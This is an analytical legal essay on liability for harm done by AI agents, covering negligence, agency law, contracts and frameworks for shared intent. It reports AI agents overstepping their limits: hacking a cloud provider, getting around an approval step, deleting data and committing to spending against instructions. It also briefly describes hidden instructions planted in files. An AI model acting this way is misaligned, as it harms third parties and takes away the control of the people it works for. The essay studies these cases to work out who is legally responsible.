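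The proposal would not directly help the storage client, because it covers only personal injury claims against developers. Its justification does not apply to users either, since they did not choose how the model works. But users choose which jobs to give an agent, what it can delete and whether it must ask first, and a court could hold them responsible for those choices. The proposal's division of work between judge and jury applies better to users. If a judge dismissed the client's claim because nobody could foresee this exact deletion, the jury would never consider whether the user should have kept a backup.

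Abungu also writes that an unexpected chain of events can defeat proximate cause in American courts, which would make them less generous to plaintiffs than the House of Lords was in *Hughes*. But in the case Abungu cites for this, a collision sent a railway engine around a circular track until it hit a passenger, and the court held that the injury was foreseeable.

### Alice's agent and the cloud provider

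Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asked more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and industry representatives to consider a case involving a careful user. Its *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) describes Alice, who uses a personal assistant agent made by company Y and keeps her personal details in a document hosted by cloud provider Z. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

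Alice asks the agent to book a popular class when registration opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance, so the agent can't open the document. It hacks into Z's servers to get it. The attack causes Z further downtime and exposes other customers' data, and some of those customers become victims of identity theft. The agent's written reasoning shows that it considered the action high-impact and would have asked Alice, but it expected her to be asleep and the class to fill up.

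The group left the negligence question undecided, though most of its points favour Alice. Members generally agreed that carelessness by anyone involved could foreseeably harm Z and its customers, but doubted that the relationships were close enough to create a duty of care. On breach, they proposed judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user". She had given a sensible instruction, and watching the agent constantly would defeat the purpose of having it. A better-worded instruction might not have helped, since the agent had apparently identified what she wanted and went ahead anyway. But the group warned that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached a decision.

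Whether the harm was too remote again depends on how the harm is described. Some members thought hacking was an abnormal escalation from running errands. Another view was that unpredictable agents mostly cause familiar kinds of harm in unfamiliar ways, so a company that runs a trading agent can foresee financial loss even if it can't foresee that the agent will steal from other people's accounts. "Financial loss" seems too broad a description, because bad trades mainly lose the company's own money while theft takes money from strangers, and different precautions prevent them.

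Other members argued that everyone now knows agents do unexpected things, so unexpected behaviour is itself foreseeable. But the group recognised that this does not identify any particular type of harm, and the limit in *The Wagon Mound* would mean nothing if no particular type had to be foreseeable. Everyone in the story may therefore have taken reasonable care, and Z and its customers may get nothing.

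Strict liability would avoid this result. The group considered making the model developer, the system provider and the deployer jointly liable without proof of fault. Z could claim from any of them, and they would settle their shares afterwards. Alice would be none of these, so she would probably pay nothing. But the paper defines a deployer to include a business that uses an agent for its own purposes, so the storage firm would be liable even if its user had taken every precaution.

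Members disagreed about whether strict liability would be fair. Supporters said it would compensate victims without making them trace a fault through a complex system. Critics feared it would create unlimited liability, give users less reason to be careful, and treat companies that invest in safety the same as those that don't. The group also discussed compromises, such as capping damages or applying strict liability only to high-risk uses.

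### What an approval step is worth

A well-known way to decide whether a precaution was necessary comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of an accident (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

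*B* < *PL*.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it is more accurate to compare the burden with the reduction in expected loss. If a precaution lowers the probability from *P*<sub>0</sub> to *P*<sub>1</sub>, the test becomes

*B* < (*P*<sub>0</sub> − *P*<sub>1</sub>)*L*.

Suppose the storage firm's agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance on each run of deleting something a client needs, and that such a loss costs $50,000 on average. The expected loss is $50 per run. An employee whose time costs $60 an hour could spend five minutes checking a single list of folders before the agent deletes anything, and would catch 80% of the mistakes. The employee could instead approve 300 files one at a time, at half a minute each, and catch 90%.

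| Precaution | Cost per run | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| Approve one list of folders | $5 | $10 | $15 |
| Approve every file | $150 | $5 | $155 |

The list costs $5 and prevents $40 of expected loss, so a firm that doesn't use it is negligent. Approving every file costs far more than it saves, so the firm doesn't have to do it. The list is worth its cost if the chance of a harmful deletion is above 1 in 8,000. If the most anyone could lose were $500, the chance would have to be above 1 in 80.

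The case for the list is very strong for a user who had watched two deletions in ten runs. Even if only one in twenty unrequested deletions destroyed a client's data, each run would have a 1% chance of doing so and an expected loss of $500.

The calculation assumes that the software blocks deletion until somebody approves. Writing "delete nothing without asking" takes almost no effort, so it easily passes the test, but it may not be enough if the agent can lose the instruction. Even a separate approval step can fail. IMDA's group heard about an agent that needed permission to release a fix from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the requirement.

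Juries do not usually do this arithmetic, and the figures here are invented. The Restatement treats likelihood, severity and the burden of precautions as the main factors in judging care. Zipursky (2009) notes that the Restatement's definition of negligence uses "foreseeable" twice, once for the likelihood of harm and once for its severity. *P* is therefore the probability a reasonable user would have estimated beforehand, even if the true probability was different.

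### "I could not have known"

Published research can change what a reasonable user should expect, but only from the time it becomes available. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), a hospital had stored glass containers of anaesthetic in disinfectant. The disinfectant seeped in through invisible cracks, and the contaminated anaesthetic paralysed two patients in 1947. A textbook drew attention to the danger in 1951. The Court of Appeal held that the hospital had not been negligent, and Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". Similarly, a court should not judge a user by tests that researchers published after the agent ran.

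By late 2026, any competent professional who runs agents for a business should foresee that an agent with permission to delete files may delete the wrong one. Researchers had found overstepping in roughly one in five runs on tasks that tempt agents to overstep, and the press had reported several destroyed databases and inboxes. This evidence doesn't establish *P* for a particular firm, because nobody knows how often everyday tasks tempt agents in this way. But a professional who knows that the rate is uncertain has a reason to run a trial on copies of the files or check the logs of earlier jobs.

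The same research can help a careful professional. If an agent rarely oversteps in tests of a certain configuration, a user who chose that configuration for that reason has evidence of reasonable care. That evidence would be much weaker if the user then changed the permissions or gave the agent a different kind of work.

A reasonable non-technical consumer does not read technical papers and may never have heard of compaction, but can still foresee that an assistant might throw away the wrong thing, as a new employee might. So the *kind* of harm, described broadly, can be foreseeable even to a consumer. But the consumer was negligent only if a reasonable person with the same limited knowledge would have taken a precaution. If the setting that requires approval is three menus deep and has an obscure name, failing to find it may be reasonable.

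### When a warning makes the user responsible

Companies can narrow this difference by warning their customers. In the Singapore hypothetical, Y states in its terms that the agent "may sometimes take unexpected actions" and that users remain responsible for what it does. This warning is so general that Alice can do little about it except not use the product. IMDA's group worried that if each company could disclaim every possible failure, the risk would fall on users, who are often the least able to understand or prevent it. Some countries, including Singapore, limit such disclaimers by law.

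Ignoring a specific warning is much harder to defend than ignoring a general one. Suppose the product tells users that the agent may forget limits during long jobs, and that switching on approval will stop it from deleting files. The user then knows both the danger and an easy way to avoid it. What the user has seen the agent do can have the same effect, for example if it has twice deleted files without asking.

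A warning to the user does not warn the client. The client never agreed to Y's terms and ordinarily isn't bound by them, although a court might consider the disclaimer when deciding what duty Y owed. The warning would help the client in a claim against the user, because it shows what the user had reason to expect. The user's position is worst if approval was on by default, the product came with a clear explanation of the danger of turning it off, and the user turned it off to save time.

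## The view that the agent's act counts as the user's own

Suppose two firms store data for clients. At one, an employee told to cut the storage bill deletes a client's only copy of an archive. At the other, an AI agent does the same. The first firm will usually have to pay, however carefully its managers chose and trained the employee, because employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, a rule called *vicarious liability*. If the client can sue the second firm only for negligence, the client has to prove that someone there was careless, so a firm could reduce its liability by replacing its staff with software.

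People who hold the third view think the agent's acts should count as the second firm's own, because the firm deployed the agent, chose what it could access and keeps the savings. They think the firm should not escape responsibility just because a machine has no intentions.

### Risky agents without intentions

Many legal rules depend on what the wrongdoer intended. AI programs don't have intentions as people do, so Ayres and Balkin warn in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that these rules might protect anyone who acts through one. They point out that the law already has two ways of dealing with people whose thoughts are hard to discover and companies that have no thoughts. It can ascribe an intention to someone regardless of what they actually intended, or it can ignore intention and compare their conduct with an outside standard, such as reasonable care.

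Under this proposal, the law would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, the people who design, maintain and use the program would also be liable if they had not acted reasonably. Where the law already requires more than reasonable conduct, as it does of someone who manages another person's money, a firm could not lower the standard by giving the job to an AI agent.

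Ayres and Balkin's main example is defamation. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Suppose someone asks a language model for a list of a politician's crimes and it invents several. It makes no sense to ask what the model knew, so Ayres and Balkin would ask whether its designers took reasonable care to prevent such output. If a person then publishes the list, Ayres and Balkin would apply the ordinary rules with some adjustments, because people do have intentions. A person who writes a prompt to get damaging material, true or not, would have the required state of mind.

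Ayres and Balkin would make the storage firm pay for using an agent unreasonably, but their argument does not imply that the user meant to destroy the archive. The argument also has a weakness. They say the law requires proof of a guilty state of mind mainly to protect liberty, since people who fear punishment for honest mistakes will avoid lawful conduct too, and that an AI program has no liberty to protect, but its user does. The Ninth Circuit had the same worry about deterring lawful conduct by people who browse with Perplexity's assistant.

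The other weak point is the presumption that programs intend whatever is foreseeable. Ayres and Balkin support it with a comment in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, under which the law treats people as having desired a result if they go ahead knowing it is certain or substantially certain. That standard is close to the one in *Woollin*, and it does not cover results that are merely foreseeable.

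### Ferguson's hammer

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, made a blunter case at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. According to Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, Ferguson was asked about an OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government health portal, and said he would resist the idea that agents "break loose" or have desires of their own. He said that when companies make such claims, the audit trails show that the agents "were instructed to go do things and they did it". He described a popular joke in which a man tells his computer to hack a website and is horrified when it does. Ferguson said that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences.

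The man in the joke asked for the hack, so he is responsible even on the narrowest view of intent. Ferguson's remark does not address the disputed case, in which the tool does something nobody told it to do. If the head flies off a hammer and hits a passer-by, the man who swung it did not intend the injury. He may have been careless if he knew the head was loose, and the maker may be liable if the hammer was defective. Calling an agent a tool helps decide who acted, but it leaves only the user's intentions to consider, and those may have been innocent.

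Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, tests the remark against the PocketOS case. In Brinsa's account, the agent ran into a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume. The agent broke PocketOS's explicit safety rules but never exceeded the access it had. Brinsa concludes that responsibility should fall on the people who supplied the access. Their role helps explain how the damage was possible, but access is not the same as permission. A shop that leaves the key to its safe in a drawer has not told the cashier to empty the safe. A court might find that PocketOS was careless with the token, but not that it ordered the deletion.

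Ferguson's approach suits the law that the FTC enforces, because the agency can act against a deceptive business practice without proving that anyone meant to deceive. Zweifel-Keegan points out in *A view from DC* that hacking laws do not extend to agents as easily. Brinsa notes that no rule, statute or court decision supports Ferguson's remark, and that he took a narrower position in 2024. That year he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, because he thought a provider was liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a customer would use the product to break the law.

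### What a legal agent has authority to do

Agency law offers a more developed way of treating one party's acts as another's. It covers people who act for someone else, such as an estate agent who sells a house for its owner. Under section 1.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the relationship arises when a principal and a legal agent both consent to the legal agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Software cannot consent, so courts can apply these rules to AI agents only by analogy. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects courts to ask whether the person or company that deployed the AI agent authorised what it did.

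*Actual authority* comes from what the principal has communicated to the legal agent, expressly or by implication. It covers whatever a reasonable person in the legal agent's position would understand the principal to want. An employee told to cut a storage bill could reasonably delete obvious junk, but would check before destroying the only copy of something that might belong to a client. The storage user who set no limits therefore probably gave no actual authority to delete the archive, and the user who wrote "delete nothing without asking" certainly did not.

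The user who had watched two deletions is in a weaker position. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz suggest that a user might implicitly authorize an act by repeatedly letting an agent do it without intervening. If a boss had twice watched a human assistant delete files and hadn't objected, the assistant could reasonably conclude that the boss didn't mind. An AI agent that starts each job with no memory of earlier ones cannot draw that conclusion, but the user's silence may still be evidence of what they were willing to allow.

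*Apparent authority* protects third parties who reasonably believe, because of something the principal has said or done, that the legal agent has authority. In the storage case, it would help the storage company, which received a valid command from the firm's own account and had no reason to question it, but not the client, who never relied on the agent's authority to delete anything.

Courts are likely to use similar reasoning when a company uses an AI system to serve customers. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay, since a company is responsible for the information on its website. But the claim was for negligent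 misrepresentation, so the passenger did not have to show that Air Canada meant to mislead him.

### Accepting the act afterwards

A principal who never authorised an act can accept it later, which lawyers call *ratification*. Under section 4.01 of the Restatement, ratification has the same effect as prior permission. Keeping the benefits can be enough to ratify an act, provided that the principal knows what happened.

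Suppose the storage company keeps deleted files for thirty days. On the third day, the user discovers that the agent has deleted the client's archive, looks at the lower bill and decides to leave things as they are. The user has probably ratified the deletion. If the user finds out on the fortieth day instead, the firm still benefits from the lower bill but can't give up the saving to get the archive back, so keeping the money is weak evidence of what the user would have wanted.

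Ratification supplies missing permission, but it cannot change what the user was thinking when the agent acted. The user who discovered the deletion on the third day did not intend it when it happened on the first. But by the third day, the user knew that the archive would be lost for good unless they restored it, and they chose to let that happen. If the law required the user to restore it, a court could find that they knowingly caused the permanent loss, even though they did not knowingly cause the original deletion.

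### Employees and frolics

An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongs without having authorised them. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, quoted in Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent*, employees act within the scope of employment when they perform assigned work or engage in "a course of conduct subject to the employer's control". They act outside it when they follow an independent course of conduct without intending to serve any purpose of the employer. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), an English judge described a servant who does this as "going on a frolic of his own".

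An employee who breaks the employer's rules may still be acting within the scope of employment. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had forbidden its drivers to obstruct rival buses. One driver pulled across the road in front of a rival bus and damaged it. The company was liable because the driver was still doing its work, though in a way it had prohibited. If courts treated AI agents like employees, the instruction "delete nothing without asking" would not protect the storage firm. It would have to pay the client whether its user had set no limits, written a clear limit or ignored two warnings.

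The concept of a frolic is hard to apply to software. A driver who leaves his route to visit a friend is serving himself rather than his employer. An AI agent has no personal errands of this kind, and almost everything it does can be connected to its task. For example, deleting the archive did lower the bill, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve OpenAI's test.

An experiment by Gervais and Nay also suggests that agents tend to keep the goal while changing the method. They asked an agent to build a small web server with a login system, then put obstacles in its way, such as missing software and denied file permissions. In fifty independent trials, the agent often tried a new approach and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. The true rate of switching could still be as high as about 6%, and the experiment covered only one kind of task. But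 if agents generally behave this way, a test based on purpose would put nearly every divergence within the scope of employment, including the most alarming ones.

Planted instructions are the obvious exception, but they are also hard to classify. Suppose hidden text in one of the firm's files leads the agent to send the archive to a competitor. An employee who sent it because a fraudster tricked them would still mean to serve the employer, but one who sent it for a bribe would not. Even if the logs show that the agent followed the hidden text, it is unclear whether a court should compare the agent to the deceived employee or the bribed one.

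A court could avoid the question of motive by asking whether the harm is a characteristic risk of the work. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returning to his ship opened the valves of the dry dock holding it, and the ship fell over. He was not trying to serve his employer, the government, but the court held the government liable because damage by a crew passing through a dock was a characteristic risk of its activities. Similarly, wrongful deletion is a characteristic risk of having an agent clear out files, but hacking a cloud provider is not a characteristic risk of having an agent book a class, as Alice did in the Singapore hypothetical. This test makes the third view resemble the foreseeability view, except that the user can be liable without having been careless.

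Like the criminal rule on accomplices, vicarious liability usually requires someone else to have committed a wrong, which software cannot do. A court would therefore have to ask whether the deletion would have been wrongful if a human employee had done it. In the storage case the answer is easy, because an employee who deleted an unfamiliar archive without checking whose it was would be negligent.

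### Contracts that no human read

Contract law has dealt for decades with contracts formed without direct human involvement. In the United States, the main state legislation on the subject is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The official comment explains that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine.

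The user's decision to run a purchasing program therefore replaces a decision to make each purchase. This departs less from ordinary contract law than it seems to, because courts have long judged contractual intention by what people say and do. In *Lucy v Zehmer* (1954), which Gervais and Nay discuss, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later insisted he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously.

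The Act gives less help to users whose agents make mistakes than to people who make their own. Under section 10, a person who mistypes an order to a company's program can cancel it if the program gave no opportunity to correct the error. The person must also report the error promptly, return anything received and not have benefited from it. If a user asks for 100 parts and the user's agent orders 1,000, the official comment classes this as a "system error", and the user must ordinarily rely on the general law of mistake. That law is much more likely to help if the seller had reason to know that something was wrong.

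The drafters also had simpler programs in mind, describing an electronic agent as a tool that can act only within its preset programming. But they recognised in 1999 that artificial intelligence might produce programs that could learn from experience and devise new instructions, and they left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. The Act also covers only transactions. If the storage agent signed a three-year contract with a cheaper provider, section 14 would help the provider enforce it, but it would not determine who is responsible for the archive's deletion.

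### *Quoine* and the programmer's knowledge

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what a party to an automated contract knew. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange where B2C2 traded through its own program. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut off the exchange's outside price data. B2C2's program could not find enough offers to calculate a normal price, so it used a fallback price that its programmer had written in for such situations and sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

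Quoine argued that the buyers had made a fundamental mistake about the price, and that a court should not enforce the trades against them if B2C2 had known of the mistake. But no human at B2C2 was watching during the trades. The majority reasoned that the program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, and therefore looked at what the programmer knew from when he wrote it until the trades. They asked whether he had realised that only a mistaken buyer would accept the fallback price, and had meant to take advantage of that. They found that he had not, so the trades stood. Lord Mance, who dissented, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. He thought such a trader would have recognised the error at once.

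The majority in *Quoine* could treat each trade as a decision the programmer had made in advance, because he had chosen a rule that gave only one result for any given market data. That reasoning does not work for an AI agent whose response to the same data can vary. The agent might buy at a suspicious price on one run and ask the user on the next, and nobody has chosen which it will do. The trial judge had anticipated this difficulty and expected the law to develop further for a computer that "could be said to have a mind of its own".

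Randomness is only part of the difficulty. Even if a language model always gave the same answer to the same input, nobody would have written a rule for each input, and the user could not work out the answers by reading the program. But a program that chooses randomly between two prices still carries out its programmer's choices if the programmer picked both prices. *Quoine* therefore depends on a person who chose the rule and whose knowledge the court can examine. B2C2's own people had written the program it used, but the user of a commercial agent did not write the agent, and the developer who trained the model knows nothing about the particular trade.

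Applying *Quoine* unchanged could also favour users too much. Suppose a seller misplaces a decimal point and offers a year's storage for $50 instead of $5,000. The user's agent records that the price is probably an error, then buys the storage anyway. If only the user's knowledge counts, the user can keep the bargain. A human buyer's knowledge would normally count as the employer's, because agency law imputes to principals what their legal agents know about the matters they handle. The user would therefore be better off using an AI agent than a human buyer, which is what Ayres and Balkin want to prevent. Lord Mance's test avoids this because it does not require any person to have known of the error.

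UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) takes a similar approach. UNCITRAL is the United Nations body that drafts model commercial laws, which have no force until a country enacts them. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. A court cannot refuse attribution "on the sole ground that the outcome was unexpected".

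Under Article 8, the other party cannot rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. If an agent with orders to buy 100 parts buys 1,000 from a regular supplier that has no reason to be suspicious, the purchase stands. If the agent offers a hundred times the normal price, the supplier should realise that something has gone wrong. For a random agent, this test is better than the one in *Quoine* because it depends on what each side could reasonably expect rather than on what the programmer had in mind when writing the program.

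### An act without a state of mind

Once a court has attributed an action to the user, Article 7 leaves the legal consequences to other rules, some of which require knowledge or intent. Gervais and Nay oppose giving an AI system legal status but support attributing its conduct to the people behind it. They argue that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility rather than for describing someone's state of mind. In contract law, it separates binding promises from jokes and casual remarks, and outward behaviour is enough to tell them apart. In criminal law, intent is the basis for blame, so they would not use an agent's persistence or autonomy as a substitute for a guilty mind.

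Courts convict companies of crimes that require intent, even though companies have no minds. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co v United States* (1909), the Supreme Court upheld a railway's conviction over illegal discounts that its managers had arranged for a sugar shipper. The managers knew what they were doing, and the law attributed their state of mind to the company. By contrast, when an AI agent acts without anyone's knowledge, a court can attribute the act to the user but has no human intention to attribute.

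A second experiment by Gervais and Nay shows where this would make a difference. They had pairs of agents negotiate a software licence 100 times, and the agents invented budget limits and cost constraints. Suppose a seller's agent lies about its costs and a customer pays more as a result. Principals are generally liable for false statements that their legal agents make within their authority, so attributing the statement to the seller is fairly easy. Fraud, however, requires dishonesty by someone. A human negotiator's dishonesty would be enough, but here the negotiator is an AI system and the seller did not know about the statement. The customer might still be able to cancel the contract, since even an innocent misstatement can justify that.

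A court could fill the gap by presuming that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its actions and that the agent's intention was the user's. It would then have to find that the user who wrote "delete nothing without asking" had intentionally destroyed the archive. Ayres and Balkin avoid this result by holding the people behind an AI program to a standard of reasonable conduct. Gervais and Nay avoid it in criminal law by focusing on whether the person who decided to deploy the agent consciously took an unjustified risk in doing so. They go too far in suggesting that a failure to stress-test a system in a high-risk setting may support a finding that the deployer was aware of the danger, because under *Global-Tech* failing to investigate is not enough for wilful blindness.

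Calling the deletion intentional could also hurt the client. Courts can award punitive damages for intentional wrongs, but liability insurance commonly excludes harm that the policyholder expected or intended. If the law treated everything an agent does as the firm's intentional act, the insurer could refuse to pay. A small firm might then be unable to compensate the client, who would have been better off if the court had held the firm liable without finding intent.

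### How much control a user has

Agency law makes principals responsible partly because they can direct the people who act for them. A principal can ask a legal agent what they plan to do, correct a misunderstanding and expect them to remember the correction. Users can do only some of this with an AI agent. Yue's agent kept deleting emails after she had told it to stop, and compaction can remove a limit without the user noticing. Users also cannot inspect a model to find out why it acted as it did, or retrain it as an employer might retrain staff.

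Employers can't observe their employees' thinking either, and the law requires only a right to control how the employees work. Gervais and Nay argue that giving an agent more autonomy should increase the user's responsibility, because anyone who delegates a decision accepts the risk of how the agent will make it. They add that principals often understand their systems better than the people who deal with those systems do. This argument is convincing for a company that has an AI agent negotiate with its customers, but much less so for Alice, who gets little from her assistant beyond saved time, has no practical way to examine it, and could face a claim from a cloud provider for far more than she could pay.

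A user who sets a goal and leaves the method to the agent may be more like a customer who hires a builder than like an employer. The builder is an *independent contractor*, and the customer is usually not liable for the builder's carelessness. But if the builder knocks down a neighbour's wall, the neighbour can sue the builder, whereas nobody can sue an AI agent. If the law excused the user as it excuses the customer, the person who lost the archive would need a claim against someone else, most obviously the company that made or supplied the agent.

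In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which supplied AI screening tools to employers, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. Unlike its software, the company can agree to act for someone, change how the product works and pay damages.

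## The view that intent is shared among everyone who shaped the system

Workday is one of several companies that may shape a single act by an AI agent. In the storage case, one company trained the model, another built it into a product and decided whether it could delete files without approval, and the user told it to cut the storage bill. People who hold the fourth view think each of them contributed part of the intention behind the agent's act. They want courts to divide responsibility among the contributors instead of looking for one person who intended the result.

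This division is harder to make for agents than for older software. According to Mukherjee and Chang's *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), courts can usually allocate responsibility if either the user closely controls the output or the maker can foresee the system's uses and harms. An agent weakens both the user's control and the maker's foresight, because it chooses its own steps and neither of them can predict those steps.

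### Five layers of human decisions

Hilbert (2026) gives the fullest version of this view in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*. Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, has testified as an expert in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, and writes mainly about the liability of companies.

The argument starts with how machine learning works. Before a system can learn anything, someone has to choose an objective function, a mathematical rule that scores how well the system is doing. Training then adjusts the system to improve its score. Hilbert concludes that human intention is present from the start and that later decisions add to it, in five layers:

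- **Layer 0, the objective.** Investors and developers choose what the system will optimise.
- **Layer 1, training.** The developer selects the data and rewards some kinds of behaviour over others.
- **Layer 2, deployment.** The company that offers the product chooses its audience, standing instructions and safeguards.
- **Layer 3, use.** The user writes the prompt.
- **Layer 4, oversight after release.** Users and operators watch for signs of harm and respond to them.

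One of Hilbert's examples shows how an early choice can cause harm that nobody wanted. The designers of an algorithm for allocating extra medical care had it predict patients' past healthcare costs instead of their health needs. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same access. The designers had no malicious purpose, but they chose what the algorithm would predict.

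Hilbert grades each party's responsibility by how specific its intention was about the particular output. In the storage case, the developer made general decisions about training and never thought about this archive. The deployer's decision to allow deletion without approval was more specific. A user who typed "delete the client's archive" would have had the most specific intention. For each party, a court would ask whether it made the decision, whether that decision contributed to a foreseeable harm, and what share of responsibility the party deserves.

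### Choosing the odds

Hilbert explains the effect of randomness with a die. A manufacturer that makes a die with only one possible result knows how every roll will end. A manufacturer that makes a fair six-sided die has chosen the odds but not any particular roll. Suppose the die causes damage whenever the same number comes up five times in a row. The manufacturer did not choose the streak that did the damage, but it did choose to sell a die that could produce one. The relevant questions are therefore whether it knew about the danger, could have made a safer die and warned its customers. A clear warning might shift responsibility to the person who rolls. (Hilbert puts the chance of a streak at 0.01%, which is right for one chosen number, such as five sixes. For any number, it is about 0.08%.)

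This is a good answer to a developer or user who says the result was random. If a company knows that its agent deletes the wrong files in 1% of clean-ups, it can't excuse itself by pointing out that nobody chose which files to delete. But the analogy is imperfect in two ways.

A developer has to test a model to discover its odds, and may never have chosen them, whereas a manufacturer can calculate the odds of a die. Hilbert argues that developers have more control than this suggests. He cites a child-safety benchmark on which safety scores for emotional grooming and manipulation ranged from 0% for one model to 90% for two others. OpenAI's score rose from 8% for GPT-4o to 90% for GPT-5.2, then fell to 77% for GPT-5.4. Hilbert attributes these differences to business choices. The rise suggests that developers can greatly improve the odds, but other training could have caused the later fall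 without anyone at OpenAI wanting it.

An agent also differs from a die in that its odds depend partly on the user. In the small experiment by Qu and colleagues, agents overstepped much more often when the prompt did not state the limits of the user's consent. A user who leaves out those limits is helping to raise the odds of overstepping as well as setting the agent to work.

### What this leaves to the user

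Hilbert holds users responsible for their prompts, any deliberate misuse, ignoring warnings, how they respond to signs of failure, and accepting a harmful result afterwards. Responsibility for permissions can fall to either the deployer or the user. Hilbert places safeguards in the deployment layer, but a user who switches off an approval step has taken over that decision.

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, describe similar duties in terms borrowed from employment. A user may be liable for negligent selection if they carelessly give a job to an unsuitable agent, and for negligent supervision if they fail to monitor it. Gabison and Xian also note that users often can't detect or fix an agent's defects, while providers can't anticipate every use. They recommend that providers and users divide the risk by contract. Such a contract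 would settle which of them ultimately bears a loss, but not what the client could claim.

The user's share of the blame may grow over time. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that negligence is hard to apply to users of agents because the harm must be foreseeable, but may become more relevant as the dangers become common knowledge. A user could therefore deserve more of the blame than someone who wrote the same prompt a few years earlier.

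### Reading the system as evidence

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a method for dividing fault after an AI system causes harm. In earlier work, they argued that separating human from machine contributions is often impossible. The newer method avoids that problem because it divides fault only among people and companies.

It treats the goals the system pursues as evidence of the purpose of the humans behind the system, its ability to predict harm as evidence of what they should have foreseen, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care they took. A court then draws a graph with a point for each person, company and AI agent, and arrows to show who influenced whom. It labels each arrow heavy, moderate or light according to how much that influence matters for liability.

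Mukherjee and Chang illustrate this with a user who asks a program called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches other programs, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The developer had designed it to put speed above legal compliance and had given it only a crude list of blocked sites. CreatorBot had also logged warnings of probable infringement. On this view, the developer therefore has a large share of the intent and the user has a small one, especially if the product never showed that it was launching other programs. The user's share would also be large if the user had named a competitor's research portal and told CreatorBot to bypass its access restrictions.

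The graph makes it harder to overlook someone's contribution, but it does not calculate anyone's share. Each arrow's weight is a judgment, and two juries could disagree about it.

Warnings in an agent's logs are also questionable evidence of what its developer knew. In the Singapore hypothetical, Alice's agent noted that hacking the cloud provider was a high-impact action and then did it anyway. Mukherjee and Chang would treat the developer as knowing about risks that its system had flagged. But no person could have read that note before the attack. The note is better evidence of a design fault, since the developer could have made the agent stop when it identified a serious risk.

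### Asking where the agent left the user's plan

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) divides liability according to how the user and the agent were working together. Yao thinks it is futile for courts to look for the user's private intent, because that is hard to prove when an instruction is vague. Yao instead borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains intention through plans, which fit into one another when people act together. Yao does not claim that an AI agent shares plans in this full sense, but a log can still show where its steps departed from the user's plan.

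Yao distinguishes three kinds of interaction. In *pure tool use*, the user controls each step, and ordinary product law applies. In *collaborative planning*, one side sets the goal and the other works out how to reach it, or the AI system recommends a course of action and a person carries it out. In *autonomous drift*, the agent replaces the user's goal with another.

To classify a harmful step, a court would ask four questions about the log:

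1. Did the user give the agent an overall goal?
2. Do the agent's recorded steps connect that goal to the harmful act?
3. Was the act within the agent's permissions?
4. Was the act irreversible, legally significant, harmful to others or outside the user's usual environment, and did the agent do it without asking?

Yao applies this to a case from the *New York Times*. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, and eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The sponsorship was a means to his goal, so this was collaborative planning, but nobody had shown it to him or asked him to accept it.

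For such cases, Yao applies the rule on independent contractors. Heyneman chose the goal and the agent chose the method, so he would generally not be liable for a method he had neither controlled nor knowingly approved. The developer or deployer might be liable for letting the agent make financial commitments without confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts, he would share the liability. In cases of drift, Yao compares the agent to an employee on a frolic, so the user is not liable and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design.

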